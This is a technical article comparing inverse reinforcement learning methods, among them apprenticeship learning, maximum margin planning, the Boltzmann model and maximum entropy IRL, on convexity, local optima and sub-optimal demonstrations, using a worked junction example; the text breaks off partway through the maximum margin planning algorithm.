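# Inverse reinforcement learning methods compared: convexity, local optima and sub-optimal demonstrations

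## What is being compared, and on what three questions?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation, from the observed behaviour of a demonstrator, who may be a person or a program. The learner looks for a reward function under which the demonstrator's decisions make sense. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward function and an algorithm finds the behaviour that collects the most reward. Many papers call the demonstrator an "expert", but the demonstrator's actual skill is one of the main points in dispute.

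IRL is useful partly because reward functions can be hard to write by hand. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, distance to the next car, lane choice and many other factors. They write that they can drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward function for driving well. Engineers often adjust a hand-written reward until the behaviour looks right. A reward also tends to transfer better than copied behaviour. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) point out that a small change in the environment can make a learned set of actions useless while the preferences behind it still apply. Researchers have used IRL to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres and to predict taxi drivers' routes.

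*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Ziebart, Maas and two colleagues, proposed a new method in 2008. A year later, the same four authors compared it with three influential earlier methods. Abbeel and Ng published the first, apprenticeship learning, in 2004, and Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich published the second, maximum margin planning, in 2006. The third is what later authors call the Boltzmann Q-value model, in which a demonstrator picks better actions more often but not always. Neu and Szepesvári used it in 2007, as did Ramachandran and Amir separately. Ziebart and his colleagues base their case for the new method on three questions. Is learning a convex problem, roughly one in which every downhill path ends at the lowest level? Can learning stall at an answer that is the best only among nearby ones? Does the method assume that the demonstrator acts optimally?

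A later version of their method, maximum causal entropy IRL, is the most popular formulation of IRL, according to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022). That is a good reason to check the inventors' argument for the method.

### Twenty trips through a junction

The standard model of a series of decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. It also has a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function. Abbeel and Ng write MDP\R for an MDP without its reward function. An IRL learner is given roughly an MDP\R and some recorded demonstrations.

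The following MDP is small enough to solve by hand with any of the four methods. A driver comes to a junction and either goes straight on to the destination or turns off towards a fork. At the fork there are two streets, one along the river and one through an industrial estate, and both lead to the destination. The learner is given one feature (a measured property) of each route, which is 0 for going straight on, +1 for the riverside street and −1 for the industrial street. The reward is w times the feature, and the learner has to infer the unknown number w. A positive w means the driver prefers the riverside street, and a negative w means the driver prefers the industrial street. Only the driver's choices may be random, and the trips are short enough to leave out discounting. The learner has 20 recorded trips.

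| Route | Feature | Total reward | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Turn off, then riverside street | +1 | w | 10 |
| Turn off, then industrial street | −1 | −w | 8 |

In this layout, one route branches off at once and two more split at a second choice. Ziebart and colleagues drew the same layout in 2008 to contrast their model with the Boltzmann model.

A policy assigns a probability to each available action in each state. The return of a trip is the total reward along it, discounted if γ is below 1, and the value of a policy is its expected return. For a driver who always turns off, the policy of always taking the riverside street has value w, and that of tossing a fair coin at the fork has value 0. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value, and a planner is any algorithm that finds an optimal policy for a given reward.

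Q*(s,a), which will be important later, is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose w = 1. Then Q* for turning off at the junction is 1, because a driver who acts optimally from there takes the riverside street. The eight trips through the industrial estate do not lower this value, because Q* is the best return the driver could still get, not the return this driver usually gets.

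With more than one feature, a linear reward is a weighted sum, w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …, and learning means finding the weights. (Ziebart and colleagues write θ for w.) The feature expectations of a policy π, written μ(π), are the expected discounted totals of each feature when someone follows π. Because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, the weights come outside:

value of π = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w · E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π)

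So a linear reward depends on a policy only through μ(π). Two policies with equal feature expectations earn the same reward under every w, even if they behave differently. In the junction example, μ is a single number, and the 20 trips average (10 − 8 + 0)/20 = 0.1. A driver who went straight on nine times in ten and took the riverside street the tenth time would also average 0.1, so every w would give that driver the same average reward as the driver in the table.

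### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

The obvious way to pose the problem is to look for a reward under which the observed behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell did this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. There are many such rewards, so the data do not single out one. Ng and Russell called this difficulty "degeneracy", and the problem is now usually called ill-posed.

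If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy has value 0, so whatever the demonstrator did was optimal. Doubling w also doubles every return without changing how policies rank, so behaviour that is optimal under w is optimal under 2w. More data of the same kind doesn't help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with observing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined.

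These problems persist in recent work. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require their rewards to add up to 1, which rules out the zero reward. But a constant reward is still possible and gives every policy the same total, and they warn that a solver may return it depending on how it breaks ties. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the problem as "fundamentally ill-posed". It also notes that, under a common model of a partly random demonstrator, demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can remove the ambiguity, but most data sets come from only one.

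With a single environment, the learner needs another criterion for choosing among the candidate rewards, or must give up on recovering the reward. Ng and Russell chose the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from its competitors. Abbeel and Ng settled for a policy that does as well as the demonstrator, and said that their algorithm need not find the true reward. Maximum margin planning looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour scores clearly higher than the alternatives. The Boltzmann and maximum entropy methods assume that the demonstrated behaviour is probable under the reward, rather than optimal.

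The junction example has the opposite problem, because only w = 0 makes all three routes optimal. If w is positive, the riverside street is the only optimal route, and 10 of the 20 trips are sub-optimal. If w is negative, only the industrial street is optimal, and 12 trips are sub-optimal. But a driver with w = 0 is indifferent between the routes, which doesn't explain why the riverside street was taken five times as often as the straight road. Under the formulation of 2000, excluding w = 0 for this reason leaves no reward that fits all the trips.

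### What counts as a sub-optimal demonstration

A demonstration is sub-optimal if it is not the best possible behaviour under the reward in question. Kim and colleagues measure by how much. In terms of feature expectations, with μ_E for those of the demonstrator, their gap is

gap(w) = max over π of w·μ(π) − w·μ_E

The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the demonstrator is optimal under w. With w = 1, the gap is 0 for a riverside trip, 1 for a trip straight on, and 2 for a trip through the industrial estate.

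A positive gap can arise in two ways. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2009) name both in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, the paper that draws the comparison: "the agent's imperfection or unobserved reward factors". A driver who likes the river might take the industrial street absent-mindedly, or might choose it because there is a bakery on it. The learner has no feature for bakeries, so the two trips are identical in its data. In this literature, "sub-optimal" often means only sub-optimal with respect to the recorded features.

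Authors differ in what they assume about the demonstrator. Ng and Russell assume the behaviour is optimal and try to extract a reward from it, and Arora and Doshi's survey describes this assumption as the usual one. Abbeel and Ng make a weaker assumption, that the expert tries to optimise a reward "without necessarily succeeding". In 2026, Kim and colleagues still wrote that IRL typically assumes an optimal demonstrator.

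### Convexity, traps and uniqueness

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A function f is convex if its graph never rises above the chord between two points on it:

f(tx + (1−t)y) ≤ t·f(x) + (1−t)·f(y) for every t between 0 and 1

A function f is concave if −f is convex, which means that its graph never dips below a chord. In a convex problem, we minimise a convex function, or maximise a concave one, over a convex set.

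Convexity matters because any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. A local minimum is a point where the function is no higher than at nearby points, while at a global minimum it is no higher than anywhere else. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, give the example of x³ − 3x, which has a local minimum of −2 at x = 1 but falls without limit as x goes to −∞. An algorithm that starts at x = 2 and takes small downhill steps will settle at x = 1 and miss the lower values.

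On a convex problem, every local minimum is also a global minimum. Suppose x is a local minimum and some distant point y has a lower value. The chord joining the function's graph at x and y slopes downwards from x, and a convex function lies on or below its chords. So there are points arbitrarily close to x with lower values, which contradicts x being a local minimum.

Fitting a probability model usually means maximising a log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data. The convenient case is when this function is concave, but many authors call such a function convex. In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues wrote of a log-likelihood they were maximising, "This function is convex for deterministic MDPs", and the 2009 paper has much the same sentence. A function that is literally convex can have a local maximum that isn't the global one. For example, x² between −1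 and 2 has a local maximum at −1, with value 1, and its global maximum at 2, with value 4. Ziebart and colleagues mean that the problem is convex, since maximising a concave function is the same as minimising its negative, which is convex.

Some disagreements in this literature are harder to resolve. Ziebart and colleagues state that maximum likelihood fitting of the Boltzmann Q-value model is a non-convex problem. *Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) fits the same model and describes the cost as convex whenever the reward is linear. Flipping a sign does not reconcile these claims, so one of them is wrong, and determining which requires a derivation.

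Being convex, being free of bad local optima and having one answer are three different properties. A convex problem has no bad local optima, but many non-convex problems have none either. The function √|x| is not convex, yet its only local minimum is at 0, and downhill steps from anywhere lead towards it. Convexity can even depend on the choice of variables. Boyd and Vandenberghe show a non-convex problem in three positive variables that becomes convex when each variable x is rewritten as exp(z). This change of variables neither creates nor removes local optima, so the original problem had no bad ones. Proving that a learning problem is non-convex is therefore not enough to show that any learner gets stuck, which requires exhibiting a bad local optimum.

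A convex function may have many minima, but a strictly convex function, whose graph lies strictly below its chords, has at most one (Thomas, 2018, *Convexity*). A constant function, for example, is convex, and every point minimises it. The function exp(x) is strictly convex but has no minimum, because it keeps falling towards zero without reaching it.

For fixed demonstrations, the gap defined above is convex in w, because it is the maximum of many linear functions of w minus another linear function. Minimising it is a convex problem, so every local minimum is global. But w = 0 is always a solution, because the gap is zero there and never negative. A learner could therefore reach a global optimum every time and still return a reward of zero everywhere, which explains nothing about the demonstrations.

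### The comparison as its authors made it

Ziebart and colleagues tie the three questions together in the related-work section of their 2009 paper, presented at a symposium on human behaviour modelling. They review the older methods in turn and then say what theirs does better.

Ziebart and colleagues object that apprenticeship learning is ambiguous. When the demonstrator is sub-optimal, no single optimal policy will generally match the demonstrated feature expectations, so the method has to mix several, picking one at random at the start of each trip. Many mixtures fit equally well, and Abbeel and Ng offer no rule for choosing one. Ziebart and colleagues add that their own model, unlike such a mixture, always gives the training behaviour a probability above zero. This implies a serious fault in using mixtures for prediction, because if a driver takes a route that none of the mixed policies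 ever takes, the mixture gives the observed trip zero probability.

They say maximum margin planning gives a unique solution but has "significant drawbacks" when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. Their own method, they argue, is more realistic because it allows the demonstrator to fall short of the best behaviour, as measured by the features the learner can see.

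They have two objections to the Boltzmann Q-value model. First, maximum likelihood estimation is non-convex, and so is MAP estimation, which looks for the reward with the highest posterior probability given the data and a prior. Second, the learned model has no performance guarantee in the MDP. They write that learning in their own model "is convex, cannot get 'stuck' in local maxima, and provides performance guarantees".

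Sorted by question, the verdicts leave some gaps.

| Method | Convex problem? | Can it stall? | Sub-optimal demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship learning | No verdict | No verdict | Needs mixtures, which can give observed behaviour zero probability |
| Maximum margin planning | No verdict, though the solution is unique | No verdict | Not realistically allowed for |
| Boltzmann Q-value model | No | Yes | Allowed for |
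| Maximum entropy | Yes | No | Allowed for |

Of the three older methods, Ziebart and colleagues criticise only the Boltzmann model for being non-convex and getting stuck in local optima. Their criticism concerns maximum likelihood and MAP estimation. By their own description, however, Neu and Szepesvári minimised a squared difference between action probabilities, and Ramachandran and Amir drew samples from a posterior distribution. It would take a separate argument to show whether those procedures have the same problems.

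Ziebart and colleagues wrote the 2009 passage to introduce their own method, and such introductions seldom cover the strengths of rival methods. The passage omits, for instance, that maximum margin planning has a convex objective, which the same authors had pointed out the year before. Still, this was not simply criticism of a rival group, since Bagnell is an author of both maximum margin planning and the paper that criticises it. The four authors also take the performance guarantee they claim for maximum entropy learning from Abbeel and Ng. Under that guarantee, a learner who matches the demonstrator's feature expectations does equally well under whatever linear reward the demonstrator has.

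## How does apprenticeship learning copy a demonstrator, and can it get stuck?

The guarantee behind apprenticeship learning has a short proof. Suppose a learner finds a policy π whose feature expectations μ(π) lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, μ_E. The demonstrator's true weights w* are unknown, but Abbeel and Ng assume that their absolute values add up to at most 1. Then the learner's return and the demonstrator's differ by

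|w*·μ(π) − w*·μ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖₂ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ 1 · ε

where ‖x‖₂ is the ordinary length of the vector x. The left-hand step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The right-hand step holds because a vector is never longer than the sum of the absolute values of its entries. So a learner who comes within ε of the demonstrator's feature expectations is within ε of the demonstrator's return, whatever w* is, and never has to find out what it is.

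Matching feature expectations is also the only way to get equal returns under every linear reward. If μ(π) and μ_E differ, reward weights proportional to μ_E − μ(π) give the two policies different returns. The proof does not require the demonstrator to be optimal, because μ_E is an average over whatever the demonstrator did.

### Searching for a match

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for such a policy by guessing rewards and planning for them.

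1. Estimate μ_E by averaging the discounted feature totals of the demonstrated trips.
2. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
3. Find the weights w under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
4. If t ≤ ε, stop.
5. Otherwise, ask the planner for an optimal policy under w, add it to the list and return to step 3.

In the "max-margin" version, step 3 is the following problem, which a quadratic programming solver can handle:

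maximise t over w and t, subject to
w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(πⱼ) + t for every policy πⱼ found so far, and ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1

The length of w is limited because doubling w would otherwise double t. Abbeel and Ng point out that a support vector machine, a standard classification tool, solves the same problem. It separates two groups of points with the widest possible gap. Here one group is the single point μ_E, the other is the learner's policies, and w is perpendicular to the boundary between them.

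When the algorithm stops, there may be no single policy on the list that matches the demonstrator. The condition t ≤ ε guarantees only that, for any weights of length at most 1, some policy on the list has a return no more than ε below the demonstrator's. Abbeel and Ng suggest either having a person inspect the policies and pick one, or having the learner mix them by drawing one at random for each trip. A mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of its members'. A second quadratic program finds the mixture whose feature expectations are closest to μ_E, and these lie within ε of it. With k features, a mixture of k + 1 policies is always enough.

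Their simpler "projection" version needs no such solver. It keeps a running mixture, with feature expectations μ̄, and repeats four steps:

w = μ_E − μ̄
π = an optimal policy under w
α = (μ(π) − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ(π) − μ̄‖₂²
μ̄ ← μ̄ + α(μ(π) − μ̄)

The number α is the fraction of the way to move from μ̄ towards μ(π) to get as close as possible to μ_E. It is also the probability of the new policy in the updated mixture, and the older policies share the remaining 1 − α.

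In the junction example, the target is 0.1. Suppose the learner starts with the policy of always going straight on, so μ̄ = 0. Then w = 0.1 − 0 = 0.1, which is positive, so the planner returns the riverside route, whose feature is 1. The step is α = (1 × 0.1)/1² = 0.1, and the new μ̄ is 0.1. The learner has matched the demonstrator after one call to the planner, with a mixture of 90% straight on and 10% riverside.

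Suppose instead that the learner starts with the industrial route, so that μ̄ = −1 and w = 1.1. The planner again returns the riverside route. Now α = (2 × 1.1)/2² = 0.55, and μ̄ = −1 + 0.55 × 2 = 0.1. This also matches perfectly, but the mixture is 45% industrial and 55% riverside.

Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on a simulated highway. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and after 30 iterations they picked a policy by inspection. One style was to hit as many cars as possible. The learned weight on collisions was positive (0.234) for this style and negative (−0.077) for the style that put avoiding collisions first. The learned driver hit cars about as often as the human, with a collision feature of 0.133 against 0.117. The human spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learned driver 32%, a looser match that resulted from picking one policy by eye instead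 of using the mixture.

### Where the convexity lies

Each policy corresponds to a point μ(π) in a space with one dimension per feature. Mixtures fill in the space between these points, so the feature expectations that a learner can reach form a convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the points. In the junction example the hull is the interval from −1 to 1. Copying the demonstrator means finding the point x in the hull that minimises

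h(x) = ½‖x − μ_E‖₂²

This function is strictly convex and the hull is a convex set. So the problem is convex, with exactly one solution x and no other local minima.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) showed that the projection method is a well-known algorithm for problems of this kind, published by Frank and Wolfe in 1956. At each step, the algorithm finds the point of the set that lies furthest in the downhill direction and moves part of the way towards it. The downhill direction of h at μ̄ is μ_E − μ̄, which is Abbeel and Ng's w. The planner finds the furthest point in that direction by maximising w·μ(π). The learner therefore never has to compute the hull, which can have a corner for every deterministic policy. A 5 by 5 grid with four actions has 4²⁵ such policies, more than 10¹⁵.

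Here the reward serves mainly as a direction for the next step, and it shrinks as the match improves. In the junction example, w is 0.1 before the first step and 0 after it, and the max-margin version also ends with w = 0 and t = 0. A learner that copies the demonstrator perfectly therefore ends with a zero reward. This still meets Abbeel and Ng's standard, since they promise only a good policy.

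The problem is convex in the mixture, but not in the probabilities of individual actions. In *ROIL*, Doko, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe a closely related search as non-convex over policies. They make it convex by searching over occupancy frequencies instead, the expected discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state.

The junction example shows that this matters. Let p be the probability of turning off and q the probability of choosing the riverside street at the fork. The expected feature is p(2q − 1), so the learner minimises (p(2q − 1) − 0.1)². Suppose it starts at p = 0 and q = 0.2, so the driver always goes straight on but would probably take the industrial street after turning off. Raising p a little sends more trips through the industrial estate than along the river, which moves the expected feature below zero and away from the target. Changing q alone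 has no effect, because the driver never reaches the fork. Small changes to both don't help either, since the expected feature cannot rise above zero while q is below ½. This starting point is therefore a bad local minimum, and a learner that adjusts p and q in small steps can get stuck there.

A learner who adjusts a mixture cannot get stuck here, because adding a small share of "turn off and take the riverside street" immediately raises the average. The two descriptions can differ in this way because they don't correspond one-to-one. At p = 0, every value of q produces the same trips.

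Apprenticeship learning has no bad local optima as long as the planner finds an optimal policy. Standard planning algorithms can do this in a small MDP. In a large one, the planner may be a learning program that adjusts action probabilities in small steps, and it can get stuck in a local optimum even though the outer search cannot. A small planning error adds only about its own size to the bound on the loss.

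### How many iterations and how many demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng prove two theorems, both for k features that lie between 0 and 1. By their Theorem 1, either version stops after at most

O( k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε)) )

iterations, where O( ) means "up to a constant factor". The proof is geometric. Let d be the current distance from μ̄ to μ_E, and let D be the greatest distance between any two points of the hull, which is at most √k/(1−γ). The new policy is optimal under w = μ_E − μ̄, so its point lies at least as far in that direction as μ_E does. The line from μ̄ to the new point must then pass within d·D/√(D² + d²) of μ_E. Every iteration shortens the distance, but by a smaller fraction as d gets smaller.

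With k = 10, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, no return can exceed 1/(1−γ) = 10 under these assumptions, so the allowed error ε is 5% of the largest possible return. If μ_E is known exactly, the proof gives a limit of about 33,000 iterations. The general bound for Frank and Wolfe's algorithm, which lacks the logarithm, gives about 16,000.

Zahavy and colleagues also improve the algorithm by adding "away steps", which reduce the share of a policy that entered the mixture early and turned out to be unhelpful. The error then falls exponentially with the number of iterations, though the rate depends on the shape of the hull.

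Theorem 2 covers the usual case in which the learner has to estimate μ_E from m recorded trips. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's return is no more than ε below the demonstrator's if

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

With the same numbers and δ = 0.05, this is

m ≥ 20/(0.05)² × ln(400) ≈ 8,000 × 5.99 ≈ 48,000 trips

Few people would give 48,000 demonstrations, but that number is a very cautious worst-case bound. In the driving experiment, Abbeel and Ng estimated μ_E from a single two-minute drive. Because there was no true reward to score the result by, they could judge it only by how the driving looked and by its feature expectations.

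Sampling error can also put the estimate of μ_E outside the hull, where no policy can match it. Zahavy and colleagues note that the formula for α may then give a value below 0 or above 1, which is not a valid probability, so the learner has to clip it to 0 or 1. The search then moves toward the nearest achievable point. The estimate cannot fall outside the hull in the junction example, because for each recorded trip, some policy makes that trip every time.

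A more serious problem arises if the recorded trips are not typical of the demonstrator. Doko and colleagues point out that teachers often concentrate on the hard parts of a task, which distorts the averages. In their example there are two states, and the demonstrator shows the right action once in each. The learner has seen the correct action in every state, but the two states appear equally often in the data, which they would not under the demonstrator's policy. The best match to these false frequencies, and therefore the global minimum, is a half-and-half mixture of the right policy and a wrong one. Their example concerns two later algorithms that match frequencies, but any learner that relies on matching can make the same error.

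### Many mixtures match equally well

The two runs on the junction example ended with different mixtures, and there are infinitely many more. Any mixture in which the riverside share exceeds the industrial share by 0.1 has the right average:

| Mixture | Straight on | Riverside | Industrial | Average feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection, starting from straight on | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.1 |
| Projection, starting from industrial | 0% | 55% | 45% | 0.1 |
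| The 20 recorded trips | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.1 |

The projection method returned the two extremes of this family, and the driver's actual behaviour lies between them. The 90/10 mixture gives probability zero to the industrial street, which the driver took eight times, and the 45/55 mixture does the same for going straight on, which the driver did twice. The example supports the objection Ziebart and colleagues raised in 2008, that many mixtures match equally well. They repeated it in their 2009 comparison, where they also made the point about zero probability. The convex problem has one solution in terms of feature expectations, but many mixtures share it, and the learner's arbitrary starting point determines which one it returns.

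They are less accurate in saying that sub-optimal behaviour makes mixtures of policies necessary. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) prove in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* that any mixture can be replaced by a single randomised policy with the same value. In each state, the new policy chooses each action in the same proportion as the mixture does across its visits to that state. The 90/10 mixture becomes a policy that turns off one time in ten and then always takes the riverside street. The conversion does not remove the ambiguity, and the industrial street still has probability zero.

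This doesn't matter if the learner only needs to perform as well as the demonstrator, since both mixtures do, but both are poor at predicting where a driver will go next. Even the equal performance depends on having the right features. If the driver gets an extra reward b from the bakery on the industrial street, the recorded trips earn an average of 0.4b from it, while the 90/10 mixture earns nothing. However, Abbeel and Ng prove that the loss from missing features stays in proportion to the largest error in the reward.

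### The guarantee depends on the units

Neu and Szepesvári (2007), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, object that the guarantee means little unless the learner knows how to scale the features. Suppose there are two features and the demonstrator's expectations are 0 and 1. The learner matches the second exactly but gets −0.1 on the first. If both features matter equally, the learner earns 90% of the demonstrator's return. But if one unit of the first feature is worth 20 times as much as one unit of the second, the demonstrator earns 1, in units of the second feature, and the learner earns −0.1 × 20 + 1 = −1, even though the distance between their feature expectations is still 0.1. Giving the first feature more weight can make the learner's return arbitrarily bad relative to the demonstrator's.

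This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1. If all the weights are divided by 21 to satisfy that assumption, the learner's loss falls to 2/21, or about 0.095, which is within the guaranteed 0.1. But the demonstrator's whole return is now only 1/21. The theorem limits the absolute loss, and whether an error of 0.1 is trivial or disastrous depends on the relative importance of the features, which the learner isn't given. An exact match avoids the problem because it remains exact however the weights are scaled.

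Neu and Szepesvári's experiment supports the objection less strongly than their algebra does. They applied random linear transformations to the features of a small grid world, so the new features could still express the true reward. The max-margin version's mean error rose from 0.047 to 0.070, a small change compared with the standard deviation of 0.148 in the original runs. They also measured how far the learner's action probabilities were from the demonstrator's, but Abbeel and Ng never promised that their method would match those probabilities.

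### Copying as a game

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, recast the problem in 2007 as a game between two players. One chooses a mixture of policies ψ. The other chooses the weights w, which must be non-negative and add up to 1, and tries to make the mixture look as bad as possible next to the demonstrator:

v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E]

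This is a zero-sum game, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem we can swap the max and the min without changing v*. Therefore v* is never negative, because for any fixed w, an optimal policy does at least as well as the demonstrator.

The game has far too many policies to write out, but a method that Freund and Schapire had devised for large games needs only a planner. Syed and Schapire's version starts with equal weights on all features and repeats three steps for T rounds:

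1. Ask the planner for an optimal policy under the current weights.
2. Compare its feature expectations with the demonstrator's, feature by feature.
3. Multiply each weight by a factor that is smaller the more the policy exceeds the demonstrator on that feature, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.

The weight therefore shifts towards the features on which the learner is doing worst. Finally, the learner mixes the T policies in equal shares. The number of rounds needed grows with ln k, compared with k ln k in Abbeel and Ng's bound. The bound on the number of demonstrations also falls, from about 48,000 trips to about 43,000 for the 10 features of the worked example, and from about 660,000 to about 60,000 for 100 features. Syed and Schapire believe that their analysis of the number of demonstrations also applies to the projection method.

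Non-negative weights require the learner to know which features are good and which are bad. If the learner knows this, the mixture can outperform the demonstrator. If not, Syed and Schapire recommend including each feature and its negative, which forces v* to be zero and returns the method to copying the demonstrator.

In the junction example, the learner isn't told which street the driver prefers, so it needs both the feature and its negative. When their weights are equal, the two cancel, every route is worth 0, and the planner can return any of them. Suppose it breaks ties by returning "straight on". The running average is then below the target of 0.1, so the weights shift towards the riverside street and the planner returns that route. The average is now too high, so the next route is the industrial one. The two streets alternate until the tenth round, when the average is exactly 0.1 and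 the weights are equal again. The ten rounds contain one trip straight on, five along the river and four through the industrial estate, the same proportions as in the driver's 20 trips.

This result is luck, because it depends on how the planner breaks ties. If the planner favours the riverside street in a tie, the same algorithm completes its cycle after 20 rounds, with 11 riverside trips, 9 industrial trips and none straight on.

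Syed and colleagues later eliminated the rounds by writing the game as a single linear program, which has a linear objective and linear constraints. Its unknowns are the occupancy frequencies. The constraints require the visits to each state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from other states. On a 48 by 48 grid with 2,304 features, a standard solver took 11 seconds, while the fastest version of the game algorithm took 1,128. A linear program is convex, so the solver cannot get stuck at a bad local optimum. But in the junction example, when both the feature and its negative are included, every mixture between 90/10 and 45/55 is optimal, and the solver determines which one is returned.

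## How does maximum margin planning make the problem convex?

Apprenticeship learning can end with a mixture of policies and a reward of zero. Maximum margin planning instead looks for a single reward function that a planner can use on new maps. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, developed it for robots that drive across open country. Such a robot has a good route planner, but someone has to specify how heavily the planner should penalize slopes, trees and ditches. The learner gets routes that a teacher chose on several maps, each with its own start and goal, and has to find weights that make the planner choose similar routes.

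Choosing the weights whose planned routes differ least from the teacher's is not a convex problem. In the junction example, the planner returns the riverside street for any positive w, which disagrees with 10 of the 20 trips, and the industrial street for any negative w, which disagrees with 12. The share of mismatches is therefore 0.5 when w is positive and 0.6 when it is negative. This function can't be convex, because a convex function on the whole line is either constant or grows without limit in some direction. It is also flat on both sides of zero, so a learner that takes small steps can't tell which direction reduces the mismatches. Ratliff and colleagues replace this kind of function with a convex one that lies above it.

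### A margin that grows with the difference

The method needs a non-negative loss, Lᵢ(π), that measures how far policy π departs from the i-th demonstration. For path planning, a natural choice is the number of states the planner visits that the teacher did not. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results after smoothing this count so that near misses add less to the loss.

They then require the demonstration to beat every alternative by a margin at least as large as that alternative's loss. A route that strays from the teacher's by one grid cell may score almost as well, but a route through the wrong valley must score much worse. Let dᵢ be the feature totals of the i-th demonstration, and μᵢ(π) those of policy π on the same map. In its simplest form, the problem is

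minimise (λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/n)(ζ₁ + … + ζₙ) over w and ζ, subject to
w·dᵢ + ζᵢ ≥ w·μᵢ(π) + Lᵢ(π) for every demonstration i and every policy π

The slack variable ζᵢ is the amount by which demonstration i may fall short of its margin, and the objective penalises this slack. The regulariser, (λ/2)‖w‖², penalises large weights. Like the limit on the length of w in apprenticeship learning, it stops the learner from widening a margin just by scaling up w.

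This is a quadratic program, but it has a constraint for every policy, and the number of policies is astronomical even on a small map. Ratliff and colleagues get round this by giving each state s a value v(s) that satisfies

v(s) ≥ reward + loss + expected v(next state), for every action in s

Values that satisfy these inequalities are at least as high as the highest total reward plus loss that any policy can achieve. So if some such v has v(start) ≤ w·dᵢ + ζᵢ, the demonstration meets its constraint against every policy. The number of constraints grows only in proportion to the number of state–action pairs and demonstrations. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, still presents IRL as a convex quadratic program with constraints of this type, requiring the demonstrated action to beat each alternative in the same state by a margin of 1.

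### Why the objective is convex

The objective charges for slack, so at the minimum each ζᵢ is exactly as large as its constraint requires. Substituting that value removes the constraints and leaves a single function of w, the hinge objective:

c(w) = (1/n) Σ hᵢ(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²
hᵢ(w) = max over π of [w·μᵢ(π) + Lᵢ(π)] − w·dᵢ

If the loss is zero everywhere, hᵢ is the sub-optimality gap from the first section. With the loss added, hᵢ is an upper bound on the mismatch, so making hᵢ small forces the mismatch to be small. If the planner's best policy under w is π̂, then w·μᵢ(π̂) is at least w·dᵢ, so Lᵢ(π̂) is at most w·μᵢ(π̂) + Lᵢ(π̂) − w·dᵢ, which is at most hᵢ(w).

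The proof of convexity has two steps. First, each policy contributes a function of the form a·w + b, whose graph is a straight line or a flat plane. Let m(w) be the maximum of these functions, and take a point tw + (1−t)w′ between w and w′. Whichever function attains the maximum there satisfies

a·(tw + (1−t)w′) + b = t(a·w + b) + (1−t)(a·w′ + b) ≤ t·m(w) + (1−t)·m(w′)

because neither bracket can exceed the maximum at its own point. This is the definition of convexity. Second, subtracting w·dᵢ changes both sides of the inequality by the same amount, so hᵢ is convex too. An average of convex functions is convex, and so is the regulariser. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same argument about a maximum to show that a more recent IRL loss is convex.

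The regulariser also makes the minimum unique. Halfway between two different points w and w′, the function (λ/2)‖w‖² lies below its chord by (λ/8)‖w − w′‖², so c is strictly convex and has at most one minimum. A minimum exists because no hᵢ is negative and the regulariser grows without limit in every direction. Maximum margin planning therefore has a convex objective with one global minimum and no other local minima.

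### Learning by planning

Ratliff and colleagues found the quadratic program too slow for large maps, where specialised planners such as A* do much better. They therefore minimise c directly. It has kinks wherever the maximising policy changes, so it doesn't have a gradient everywhere, but it always has a subgradient. This is a vector g for which

c(w′) ≥ c(w) + g·(w′ − w) for every w′

To find one, the learner takes any policy πᵢ* that attains the maximum in hᵢ and uses the slope of that policy's own function. The function touches hᵢ at w and never rises above it, so the inequality holds. The algorithm starts from w = 0 and repeats three steps:

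1. For each demonstration, add the loss to the current reward and ask the planner for an optimal policy πᵢ*.
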